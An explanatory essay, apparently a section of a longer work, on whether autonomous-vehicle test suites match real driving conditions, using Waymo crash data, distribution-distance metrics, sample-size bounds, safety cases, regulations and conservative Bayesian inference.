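On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo vehicles stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a remote worker a request for confirmation. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the company says its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

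A test with one vehicle at one dark signal would probably have gone well, because the remote worker would have answered quickly. Suppose the remote team can answer 40 requests a minute and normally gets ten. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute, and after five minutes 300 vehicles are waiting. The outcome for each vehicle therefore depends on how many others are requesting help at the same time. The operating condition δ would have to include this number, which a simulator that runs one vehicle at a time leaves out.

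The harm also reached people who weren't using the service. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it a day later. Events other than power cuts can also affect many vehicles at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in the same city, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

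### Averages as a measure of total harm

On average, Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The company's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or about 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. The rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries is 95% lower.

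Waymo made this comparison itself. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that the company adjusts the human rate for injury crashes that drivers don't report. But an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, found a similar reduction of 81% in injury crashes over 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

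The IIHS study also shows how hard it is to break down such an average. Across all the cities, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers, but in Austin it was 4% above. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts only 64 such driverless crashes in all the cities. Even if all 64 had happened in Austin, chance could easily shift the rate by 12%, so the 4% doesn't show that Waymo is worse than human drivers there.

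The school buses and the power cut have little effect on these crash rates, because Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled behavior and a stalled car doesn't count as a crash. The figures also combine many versions of the software, so a fault in a new release would barely change them at first. If a condition makes up 0.1% of the miles, the overall average could be 0.67 injury crashes per million miles even if the rate in that condition were as high as 670, nearly 180 times the human average. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that such aggregate figures can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases.

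Defenders of averages can reply that the average determines how many people get hurt. If one vehicle causes 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and another causes 3.77, replacing the second with the first prevents 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of where the remaining crashes happen. Rejecting the safer vehicle because it does badly on ice would lead to more injuries overall.

This reply is right if the average includes all the harm that matters, comes from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, and counts harms that simply add up. Crash rates don't include the harm from blocking a fire engine, and 100 stalled cars on one evening can do more damage than one stalled car on each of 100 evenings. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports Waymo's caution that it practically never snows in the areas it studied, so the figures don't show how safe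 its vehicles would be in a snowy city. The reply also assumes that it doesn't matter who gets hurt. The ten people on the mountain pass could reasonably disagree, especially if nobody told them their risk was a hundred times the average.

If the operator can choose where the vehicle drives, even someone who cares only about the overall crash rate needs the conditional rates. Suppose that on 1% of the miles the vehicle causes 40 injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers cause ten. Those miles then contribute 0.40 to the vehicle's overall rate of 0.67. Leaving them to human drivers lowers the overall rate to 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37 per million miles, so the best policy is to use the vehicle only on the other 99%.

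Waymo restricted its service in this way in November 2026. A California regulator barred its vehicles from freeways after several entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so the 82% does not cover them.

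## Measuring whether test conditions match the field

A test suite is representative if conditions appear in it about as often as they do in the field. To check this, engineers can sort the tests and a set of field records into cells, such as "wet road at night", and compare the share of tests in each cell with the share of field records. Several formulas summarize that comparison as a single number.

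### Distance and coverage

Let p_k be the share of tests in cell k and q_k the share of field conditions there, with K cells in all. The total variation distance, which earlier limited the gap between V_P and V_Q, is then

$$d_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k-q_k|$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both sets of shares with their average, m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2:

$$D_{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

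The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0, when the tests and the field have the same share in every cell, to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when they have no cell in common. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. For small mismatches, the divergence shrinks with the square of the difference, so it can look misleadingly small. For example, a divergence of 0.0001 can correspond to a total variation distance of 1.4%.

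A coverage metric measures the share of cells that contain at least one test and ignores frequencies. The next table lists the scores of two test suites for the vehicle from the first section, which fails in 0.1% of wet conditions and 40% of icy ones.

| | Dry | Wet | Icy | Cells covered | d_TV | D_JS | Expected share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 90% | 9% | 1% | | | | 0.409% |
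| Suite without ice | 90% | 10% | 0% | 2 of 3 | 1% | 0.004 | 0.01% |
| Suite with equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3 of 3 | 56.7% | 0.20 | 13.4% |

The suite without ice matches the field almost perfectly by either distance, yet it understates the failure rate by a factor of 41. The suite with equal shares would expose the problem on ice within a few tests, but its failure rate is 33 times the field rate.

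Both scores also depend on how the engineers divide conditions into cells. If they merge wet and icy roads into one "slippery" cell, the suite without ice covers every cell and its distance from the field falls to zero. Merging cells can never increase the distance, so readers need the list of cells to interpret a reported distance.

Comparing each attribute separately hides mismatches too. When a model treated the commuter van's attributes as independent, it matched the frequency of each one, but its joint distribution differed from the van's by at least 2.4 percentage points.

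### Manoeuvres described by continuous numbers

Cells work badly for something like a braking manoeuvre, which de Gelder and colleagues describe by 53 numbers. Their representativeness metric uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest cost in a transport problem like the one with bakeries and shops. If G is the set of generated manoeuvres and H a set of recorded ones, then

$$W(H,G) = \min_{T}\sum_{i,j} \Delta(h_i,g_j)\,T_{ij}$$

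where Δ is the distance between two manoeuvres and T_ij is the share that moves between them. Each recorded manoeuvre supplies an equal share of the total, and each generated one receives an equal share.

A generator that simply copied its training records R would match them perfectly without adding any variety, which is why the metric uses held-back records H and adds a penalty for being closer to R:

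$$M = W(H,G) + 0.25\,\big[\,W(H,G) - W(R,G)\,\big]$$

For braking, copying the training records scored 0.967, worse than the 0.84 for the paper's own method. The first term was about the same for both, so most of the difference came from the penalty.

These scores are distances in scaled units, not probabilities, and they change if the analyst gives speed more weight than duration. A small Wasserstein distance also doesn't limit the failure rate. Suppose a vehicle fails whenever friction is below 0.3, every test has a friction of 0.301, and every road has 0.299. The distance is only 0.002, but the vehicle passes all its tests and fails on every road. The Wasserstein distance is better suited to quantities that change gradually with the conditions, such as average stopping distance.

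### A published example with 32 cells

All these formulas need the field frequencies, which engineers know only from limited records. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) propose reporting an interval for the distance instead of a single value. Their example has five attributes with two classes each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which makes 32 cells. The suite contains 1,600 synthetic scenarios (described traffic situations) and deliberately oversamples hard conditions. For instance, adverse weather gets 1.4 times its normal weight relative to clear weather, and night gets 1.25 times its normal weight relative to day.

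For the field, they start from a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary records collected before the real ones. Its strength n₀ is the number of imaginary records, and y_k is the share of them in cell k. After n real records, of which c_k fall in cell k, the estimated field frequency is

$$\hat q_k = \frac{n_0\,y_k + c_k}{n_0+n}$$

Because nobody knows how strong the prior should be, the paper uses a set of priors with strengths from 5 to 20. Across this set, the total variation distance between the test suite and the field ranges from 0.0011 to 0.0045, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 0.00004. The paper concludes that the suite is highly representative.

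The distances follow a suspicious pattern. Suppose the "field" counts c_k were the suite's own counts. The difference between the estimated field frequency and the suite's share p_k would then be

$$\hat q_k - p_k = \frac{n_0}{n_0+1{,}600}\,(y_k-p_k)$$

so the distance would be n₀/(n₀ + 1,600) times a constant, namely the distance between the prior and the suite.

| Prior strength n₀ | Reported distance | n₀/(n₀ + 1,600) | Reported distance divided by this |
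|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00114 | 0.00312 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.00227 | 0.00621 | 0.365 |
| 15 | 0.0031 | 0.00929 | 0.334 |
| 20 | 0.00452 | 0.01235 | 0.366 |

Three of the four rows give nearly the same constant, and the fourth would too if its distance were 0.0034. The distance goes to zero as n₀ does. If separate field records were used, it would instead approach the distance between the suite and those records.

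Even if the suite matched the field exactly, chance would also typically make 1,600 independent field records differ from it by about 5%, more than ten times the largest reported value. The paper lists no separate field counts and uses the same letter for the counts in the suite and in the field, so the suite's own proportions probably served as the field data. That would not explain why the probabilities printed in the paper put the prior and the suite 0.106 apart, not 0.366.

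The example therefore shows how to do the calculation and how little a prior weighted as 5 to 20 records affects the result when there are 1,600 real ones. It doesn't show that the suite matches the conditions in any field. If field conditions followed the paper's own prior, the suite would differ from them by 10.6%, as expected after deliberate oversampling.

The interval also leaves out most of the uncertainty, because it is calculated from the posterior mean and so reflects only the choice of n₀. Frequencies drawn from the posterior would typically be about 5% away from the suite's. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe their example as simplified, and they leave for future work the problem that a suite and its field estimate often come from the same data.

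### How many field records a distance requires

Suppose engineers want to know the field frequencies of K cells to within a total variation distance of δ. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, gives a short proof of how many records are enough. The distance exceeds δ only if the records overstate the probability of some group of cells by more than δ. For one particular group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to e^(−2nδ²) after n independent records. There are 2^K possible groups, so the chance that it happens for any of them is at most 2^K·e^(−2nδ²). Setting this equal to β gives

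$$n = \frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2\delta^2}$$

| Distance δ | Records for 32 cells | Records for 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 139,000 |
| 1% | 126,000 | 3.5 million |
| 0.1% | 12.6 million | 348 million |

These figures are for 95% confidence. The number of records needed grows in proportion to K/δ², and no method can avoid that growth, although the constant may vary. For 1,000 cells and δ = 0.001, K/δ² is a billion, and the explicit formula still requires about a third of that. If the number of cells is unlimited, no number of records is enough for every distribution, as *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes.

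A certified failure rate for the field has to include the total variation distance, so it can't be lower than δ. With 1,600 real field records in 32 cells, δ is 8.9% at 95% confidence. Even if a vehicle never failed a test, and the suite had exactly the same share of tests in each cell as the records, the certified rate would be at least about 9%. Certifying a limit of one failure in a million would take about 13 trillion records. Total variation distance can therefore support certified rates of a few percent, and perhaps 1% with few cells and a large fleet, but not the rates people expect of safety-critical systems.

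The requirement is so demanding because the distance has to hold for every group of cells in which some controller might fail. Engineers who know more about how their own vehicle fails need far fewer records. If it fails only when friction is below some limit, they need only the share of roads below each friction value. Estimating all those shares to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million records at 95% confidence, however finely they divide the range. They can also avoid estimating the distance by testing the vehicle on faithful replays of new records. About 3,000 replays without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 0.1%.

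### Why finding no difference doesn't establish a match

An easier approach is to test statistically for a difference between the suite and the field, and to treat the suite as representative if the test finds none. The engineers start by assuming that the two match, and give up that assumption only if the records would be very unlikely under it.

Suppose 1% of the tests are on ice, but 3% of real roads are icy. The engineers check 100 field records and will conclude that the suite doesn't match the field if four or more are icy, which would happen less than 2% of the time if the true share were 1%. With a true share of 3%, they would see fewer than four icy records about 65% of the time, and so accept a suite that underestimates ice by a factor of three. With only ten records and a cutoff of two icy ones, they would miss the difference about 97% of the time, so a team that collects very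 few records will almost always accept its suite.

Some tests need fewer records when there are many cells. According to *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (Waggoner, 2014), the number of records needed to detect a departure from equal frequencies across K cells grows only with √K, while the number needed to learn the frequencies grows with K. But these tests distinguish an exact match from a difference of at least a chosen size, and no real suite matches the field exactly. With enough records, an engineer could reject any suite over differences too small to matter.

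It is better to assume a mismatch until the records rule it out, and to calculate how large a mismatch they still allow. If one of the 100 field records is icy, the observed share matches the suite's 1%, but at 95% confidence up to 4.7% of roads could be icy. The vehicle that fails on 40% of icy roads would then have a failure rate of about 1.9%.

### Waymo's dynamic benchmark

When failure rates are known cell by cell, engineers don't need a single distance, because they can weight each rate by how often its cell occurs. Waymo does this with human crash rates, to compare its robotaxis with people who drive in the same places. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, divided three US counties into squares of about 1.27 square kilometres. If λ_s is the human crash rate per mile in square s and m_s is the number of miles Waymo drove there, the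 benchmark is

$$\text{Benchmark} = \frac{\sum_s m_s\,\lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s}$$

This is the crash rate human drivers would have if they spread their miles over the squares in the same proportions as Waymo. The calculation re-weights by density ratios, as engineers do when they apply test results to a new deployment.

Over 21.9 million driverless miles, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 38% in San Francisco, 21% in Los Angeles and 14% in Phoenix. The San Francisco rate rose from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles because Waymo drove more in the parts of the city where people crash more often. The human rate of serious-injury crashes rose by 47% in San Francisco but showed no clear change in Los Angeles.

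The benchmark also changed as the service grew. Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the adjustment initially lowered the human crash rate. It began to raise it once the service expanded to the northeast of the city.

Chen and colleagues also adjusted for time of day in San Francisco, separately from location and using traffic data from 2016. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for all drivers. Over the five time windows in the study, the total variation distance between Waymo's driving and everyone else's was 28%, yet the adjustment raised the rate of police-reported crashes by only 7%. The effect was small because crash rates don't differ that much between the windows. For the suite without ice, the distance was only 1%, but the failure rate was 41 times too low. A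 distance is therefore a poor guide to the error in a failure rate unless one also knows how much the rate varies between cells.

A later study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, accounted for time of day and day of the week as well as location, over 127 million miles up to September 2025. It found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 am were 2.0 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends, depending on the type of crash. Those hours account for 1.5% of human miles and about four times that share of Waymo's, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Adjusting the human crash rates to match where and when Waymo drives raised them by 41% to 71%.

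Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 82% lower than that matched benchmark. Without the matching, it would still have looked lower than the human rate, but by 69% to 75%.

Waymo still adjusts the human crash rate only for location on its public safety page. Its current human benchmark, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, is an average over five metropolitan areas, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each. The human rates range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If Waymo had driven twice as many miles in San Francisco and the same number elsewhere, the benchmark would be 4.46, even though the human rate in each area would be unchanged.

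The method can adjust only for conditions with records of both crashes and miles driven. Chen and colleagues found no record of miles driven in severe weather, so they couldn't adjust for it. They also warn that other differences can remain within a square or time window, and that coarse cells can average out the effect of the adjustment.

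## Arguing representativeness in a safety case

Before a vehicle goes into service, its developer has to convince a regulator or its own management that the test results will hold on the road. Many developers do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim, such as "this van will break the requirement on at most 1% of its drives", then gives supporting evidence, such as test logs, and the reasons that evidence is good enough.

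Logs of simulated tests show only that the van rarely fails under the sampling distribution P. To conclude that it also rarely fails on real drives, the developer has to claim that the test conditions resemble the conditions in use, and support that claim with separate evidence.

### The argument for the road example

Suppose engineers have improved the vehicle from the first section, and it now passes 10,000 simulated drives drawn from the mix of 90% dry, 9% wet and 1% icy roads. They want to claim that it will fail on at most 1% of drives in a delivery service. The next table breaks down the claim that the tests resemble the service. Its last column lists defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or its evidence worthless. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions that *Assurance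 2.0*, an approach to building safety cases, treats defeaters explicitly.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| No kind of road is more than twice as common in the service as in the tests | 2,000 recorded drives on the delivery routes over several winters | A harsher winter, or a new customer on a mountain road |
| The van rarely meets conditions that the tests leave out | All 2,000 recorded drives fit into the tested cells | Something the recordings didn't measure, such as tyre wear |
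| Ice, darkness and heavy traffic coincide at most twice as often as in the tests | Joint counts from the same recordings | A change in delivery hours |
| The van rarely fails on the road where it passes in the simulator | 1,000 real drives in the service area, each repeated in the simulator | Aquaplaning, or a software update that exposes a different simulator error |
| The other claims stay true after release | Monthly counts from the vans' logs | Logs that omit road conditions, or managers who ignore them |

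With ε as the limit on V_P from the tests, the ratio bound Mε covers the tested conditions. Adding the share u of drives in conditions that the tests leave out, and the share s that would pass in the simulator but fail on the road, gives

$$V_{\text{road}} \le M\varepsilon + u + s$$

If the engineers split a 5% chance of error equally between their estimates of these four numbers, the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.38. With M = 2, the bound is

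$$2\times\frac{4.38}{10{,}000}+\frac{4.38}{2{,}000}+\frac{4.38}{1{,}000}\approx 0.088\%+0.219\%+0.438\% = 0.745\%$$

This supports the 1% claim unless a defeater turns up. But if the van passed all 1,000 real drives, those drives alone would bound its failure rate at 0.3%. The longer argument becomes useful after a software update, because the real drives tested the old software, while the engineers can rerun the simulated drives on the new software overnight. They can keep using the 0.438% figure only if they can show that the update doesn't change where the simulator is wrong.

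### Checking the simulator and the logs

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a test for the simulator claim. They accept the simulator if the share of failures in simulation is within a set tolerance of the share on the road, with a set confidence.

In their example, a near miss counts as a failure. Near misses occur in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). For a tolerance of two percentage points, the calculated confidence is 83%, short of the required 95%. The engineers then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and passes.

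The tolerance in this example is more than half the failure rate. Once the simulator passes, the engineers run it 50,000 times and get a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%, but that interval is for the simulator's failure rate, and the real rate could be well outside it. They also compared the simulator with the same 500 road scenarios they had used to adjust it, which is like tuning a controller on its own test conditions. New road scenarios would be a fairer check. Zhao and colleagues warn that if failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, so an inaccurate simulator could pass.

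Monitoring after release can catch a change in how often conditions occur, but at first only a fairly large one. Suppose the operator expects ten icy drives in the first 1,000 and suspends the service if there are 20 or more. This rule triggers about 98% of the time if the true share of icy drives is 3%, but only about 53% of the time if it is 2%. These figures assume that drives are independent. Ice tends to affect whole days at once, so the rule would be less reliable in practice.

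The logs also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. In their made-up example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one narrow set of conditions, such as dry urban junctions in daytime with one version of the software. It intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses two dangers. A coarse log would record these only as four failures. Salako and Muhammad show that conclusions from such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the analyst tries to be cautious.

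### What the rules and standards require

Current rules and standards leave the choice of distribution to the developer. Several require coverage of the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), and some indirectly require knowing how often those conditions occur, because they limit overall risk.

| Document | Status | Requirement for test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, on hazards without a component fault | Standard, 2022 | Criteria for acceptable remaining risk, and a search for unknown hazardous situations |
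| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Specification, 2024 | Defined coverage of the operational domain |
| UL 4600, on autonomous products | US standard, third edition 2023 | A safety case, with no fixed failure rate to meet |
| AMLAS, on machine learning in autonomous systems | University of York guidance, 2021 | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data |
| EASA's concept paper on machine learning in aviation | Non-binding guidance, 2024 | Complete and representative data |
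| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with amendments | A limit on remaining risk, evidence for assumptions, and test coverage |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted June 2026 | A safety case and monitoring after release |

The guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, comes closest to requiring a justified distribution. It defines data as representative when their key characteristics are distributed similarly to those in actual use. AMLAS also covers proportions, but data can meet its criterion of balance without matching field frequencies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that under ISO/PAS 8800, developers take the boundaries between classes of conditions from other standards or from expert judgement, and the reported coverage depends on those boundaries.

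ISO 26262, the older standard for component faults, already uses rough frequencies. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, controllability, and exposure, meaning how often the situation occurs.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: within a fixed area, between fixed points, and in automated valet parking. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Under the original text, the manufacturer defines acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and a footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence through driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death.

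The manufacturer also has to show that the system won't increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant traffic situation. The overall comparison depends on how often each situation occurs. The regulation requires evidence for the parameter values used in the tests, for instance from data collection or accident records. For critical situations, these values should cover what is reasonably foreseeable, even if no database contains it. Authorities can use minimum coverage thresholds to assess the results. A test suite with equal shares of dry, wet and icy roads could meet these thresholds, so they can't replace evidence of how often each condition occurs.

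Some of the regulation's requirements do not depend on a distribution of operating conditions. Suppose another vehicle cuts in while driving 60 km/h slower than the automated one. If the automated vehicle carries only seated, belted passengers, it must avoid a collision whenever more than 1.64 seconds remain before impact and the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. This requirement applies in all weather, however rarely such a cut-in occurs.

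Countries adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems at the UN on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A co-chair of the drafting group described the rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass-or-fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the regulation as Regulation 185. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so it can't take effect before late December 2026.

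GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a parallel technical regulation that requires testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the regulation's draft doesn't set a single performance threshold.

Regulation 185 requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed amendment to the draft guidance that would have manufacturers explain how they determine that level of safety, without presuming that any one approach is better. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working party expected a vote on the guidance in March. Until then, assessors will have little shared basis for deciding whether a manufacturer has justified its test conditions.

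### Published safety arguments

Aurora, which began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025, has published the claims in its safety case. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The five supporting claims are that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and that the company is trustworthy. Representative testing would belong under "proficient", but the list doesn't include evidence, so readers can't tell from it how often rain or roadworks appeared in the tests. Aurora started on one route, in daytime and good weather. Such limits greatly reduce the number of conditions whose frequency a developer has to justify.

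Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance work through a more detailed argument for a car that parks itself. The car must not hit a pedestrian while the car is moving. A Bayesian network combines evidence about the training data, the robustness of the neural network and the testing with current measurements of conditions such as fog and light. It updates the confidence in the car's safety as the car drives. The argument depends less on how often fog occurs, because the network takes the present fog into account.

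The argument still depends on the choice of simulated runs. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used such runs to refine the limits of the ODD automatically. Their list of attributes defines fog as visibility. If their rules use the same definition, then in heavy rain and at higher speeds they accept visibility up to 2,615 metres but reject anything better. Clearer air shouldn't make a pedestrian harder to detect, so a reviewer should ask whether the runs were a poor sample.

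### Road miles as samples from the real distribution

A developer can avoid most of the argument about P by testing on the roads where the vehicle will operate. The conditions then come from the deployment distribution Q itself, and there is no simulator to validate. The difficulty is the number of miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far a fleet would have to drive without a fatal crash to match human drivers at 95% confidence:

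$$\frac{\ln 20}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Driving 275 million miles seemed out of reach at the time, since a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and was adding roughly 50 million a quarter, so it probably passed 275 million in early July.

Driving 275 million miles establishes the result only if there is no fatal crash, and a single fatal crash raises the required distance to 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes one unchanging system, whereas Waymo's total combines many software versions. A release that stayed in use for one quarter would cover 50 million miles, which could only bound the rate at 6 deaths per 100 million miles, 5.5 times the human rate. That human rate is a US average that includes rural roads and freeways, so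 it isn't a matched benchmark for a city fleet.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Road miles are easier to use as evidence if engineers can combine them with what they knew before testing. A Bayesian calculation does this, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution over possible failure rates, which hardly anyone can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others, requires only a few statements that engineers can defend. It uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim.

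In a simple version, the engineers have confidence θ, before any road driving, that the rate of fatal crashes is at most λ₀ per mile. They want to show that it is below a higher limit λ₁. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at λ₀, because a clean record is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the remaining 1−θ just above λ₁, where a clean record is most likely among the unacceptable rates. After n miles without a fatal crash, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of at least

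$$\frac{\theta\,e^{-\lambda_0 n}}{\theta\,e^{-\lambda_0 n}+(1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda_1 n}}$$

Take the human rate as λ₁ and a tenth of it as λ₀. The number of clean miles for 95% confidence then depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence θ in the tenfold target | Clean miles required |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

With weak prior knowledge, this takes more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) similarly conclude that prior knowledge helps substantially when the vehicle's design justifies strong expectations of safety. But the 90% also needs to be justified, and a justification based on simulated tests relies on the same claims about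 frequencies and the simulator as the argument for the delivery van.

### Moving to a new city

Suppose the vehicle has driven its 76 million clean miles in one city and then moves to another. Those miles came from the first city's distribution, so they don't count directly as tests in the second. The engineers can still use them if they have some confidence, say 80%, that the vehicle is at least as safe in the second city as in the first.

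In the old city, the worst-case confidence in the tenfold target stays at 90% however many clean miles the vehicle has driven, because the other 10% of the prior could lie just above the target. In the new city, the 10% and 20% doubts might not overlap, which leaves a confidence of at least 70%. The formula with θ = 70% then requires another 214 million clean miles. If the engineers were 95% sure that the vehicle is at least as safe in the new city, it would require 123 million. Records showing that the new city has similar weather and traffic could justify such confidence, but snow or trams that the old city lacked would weaken it.

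Salako and Muhammad describe work that uses a similar assumption of improvement to reuse evidence from before a change to the vehicle. They also describe "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Peter Bishop and colleagues for deploying in stages. Instead of bounding the long-run failure rate, it bounds the chance, at each stage, of operating without a failure over a limited distance ahead.

For example, suppose engineers have 70% confidence that the vehicle has no fault that could cause a fatal crash in the new city. It then drives n miles there without one. The chance that the next n/10 miles are also free of fatal crashes is at least

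$$\min_{\lambda}\;\frac{0.7+0.3\,e^{-1.1\lambda n}}{0.7+0.3\,e^{-\lambda n}} \approx 98.7\%$$

The minimum covers every fatal-crash rate λ that a faulty vehicle might have. A fleet that starts small and expands in proportion to its clean record therefore exposes few people at first. But the bound is useful only if each stage's conditions resemble those of the earlier stages, so a summer record wouldn't support expansion in winter.

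### Whether to put a number on unknown conditions

Some safety researchers want developers to state a distribution and calculate the remaining risk. Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that even a test suite with 100% coverage leaves that risk unknown. They also cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure on average only once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing many such faults would barely make the software safer.

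Defenders of coverage can reply that their tests are meant to find failures, and that random tests waste effort on easy conditions. Zhao and colleagues show that this isn't always true. Applied to the road example, their model assumes that one fault makes the vehicle fail in 0.4% of conditions, and that engineers remove the fault as soon as a test reveals it. After 300 tests, the expected failure rate is:

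| Location of the fault | Tests in field proportions | A third of the tests on each road type |
|---|---|---|
| Icy roads only | 0.12% | Practically 0% |
| Dry roads only | 0.12% | 0.26% |

Equal shares work far better when the fault affects a rare class and worse when it affects a common one.

A more serious objection is that a safety case may miss conditions nobody has thought of. Phil Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, argued in 2018 that the real world might contain a heavy tail of surprises, with so many rare kinds that fixing them one at a time hardly lowers the total risk. He concluded that vehicles must detect unfamiliar conditions and stay safe in them. Critics of quantification can add that a distribution fitted to records gives little or no weight to surprises, so a figure such as 10⁻⁷ is largely an assumption even though it looks like a measurement.

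Supporters of quantification can reasonably answer part of this. As with kinds of failure, engineers can bound the total probability of surprises without naming them. If 2,000 recorded drives contain no surprises, the probability of one occurring on a drive is at most 0.15%, at 95% confidence. A detector for unfamiliar conditions doesn't remove the need for a distribution, because it will miss some of those conditions, and its miss rate depends on which ones occur.

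However, a limit of 0.15% is far too high when a failure means a fatal crash, and it holds only while future conditions come from the same distribution as the records. Zhao and colleagues accept that testing alone can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates, and they list changing roads and traffic among the unsolved problems. The critics therefore seem right that the figure depends mostly on prior beliefs for rates near 10⁻⁷. Records can support the frequencies when rates are around 1% or 0.1%, and a regulator can't tell from coverage alone whether a known failure will happen every week or once in ten years.

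A safety case can also report the contribution from unknown conditions separately instead of giving only the total. In the delivery example, 0.219 of the 0.745 percentage points come from conditions that the tests leave out. A regulator who sees only the total doesn't learn that about 29% of the permitted failures are in conditions where nobody has tested the van.
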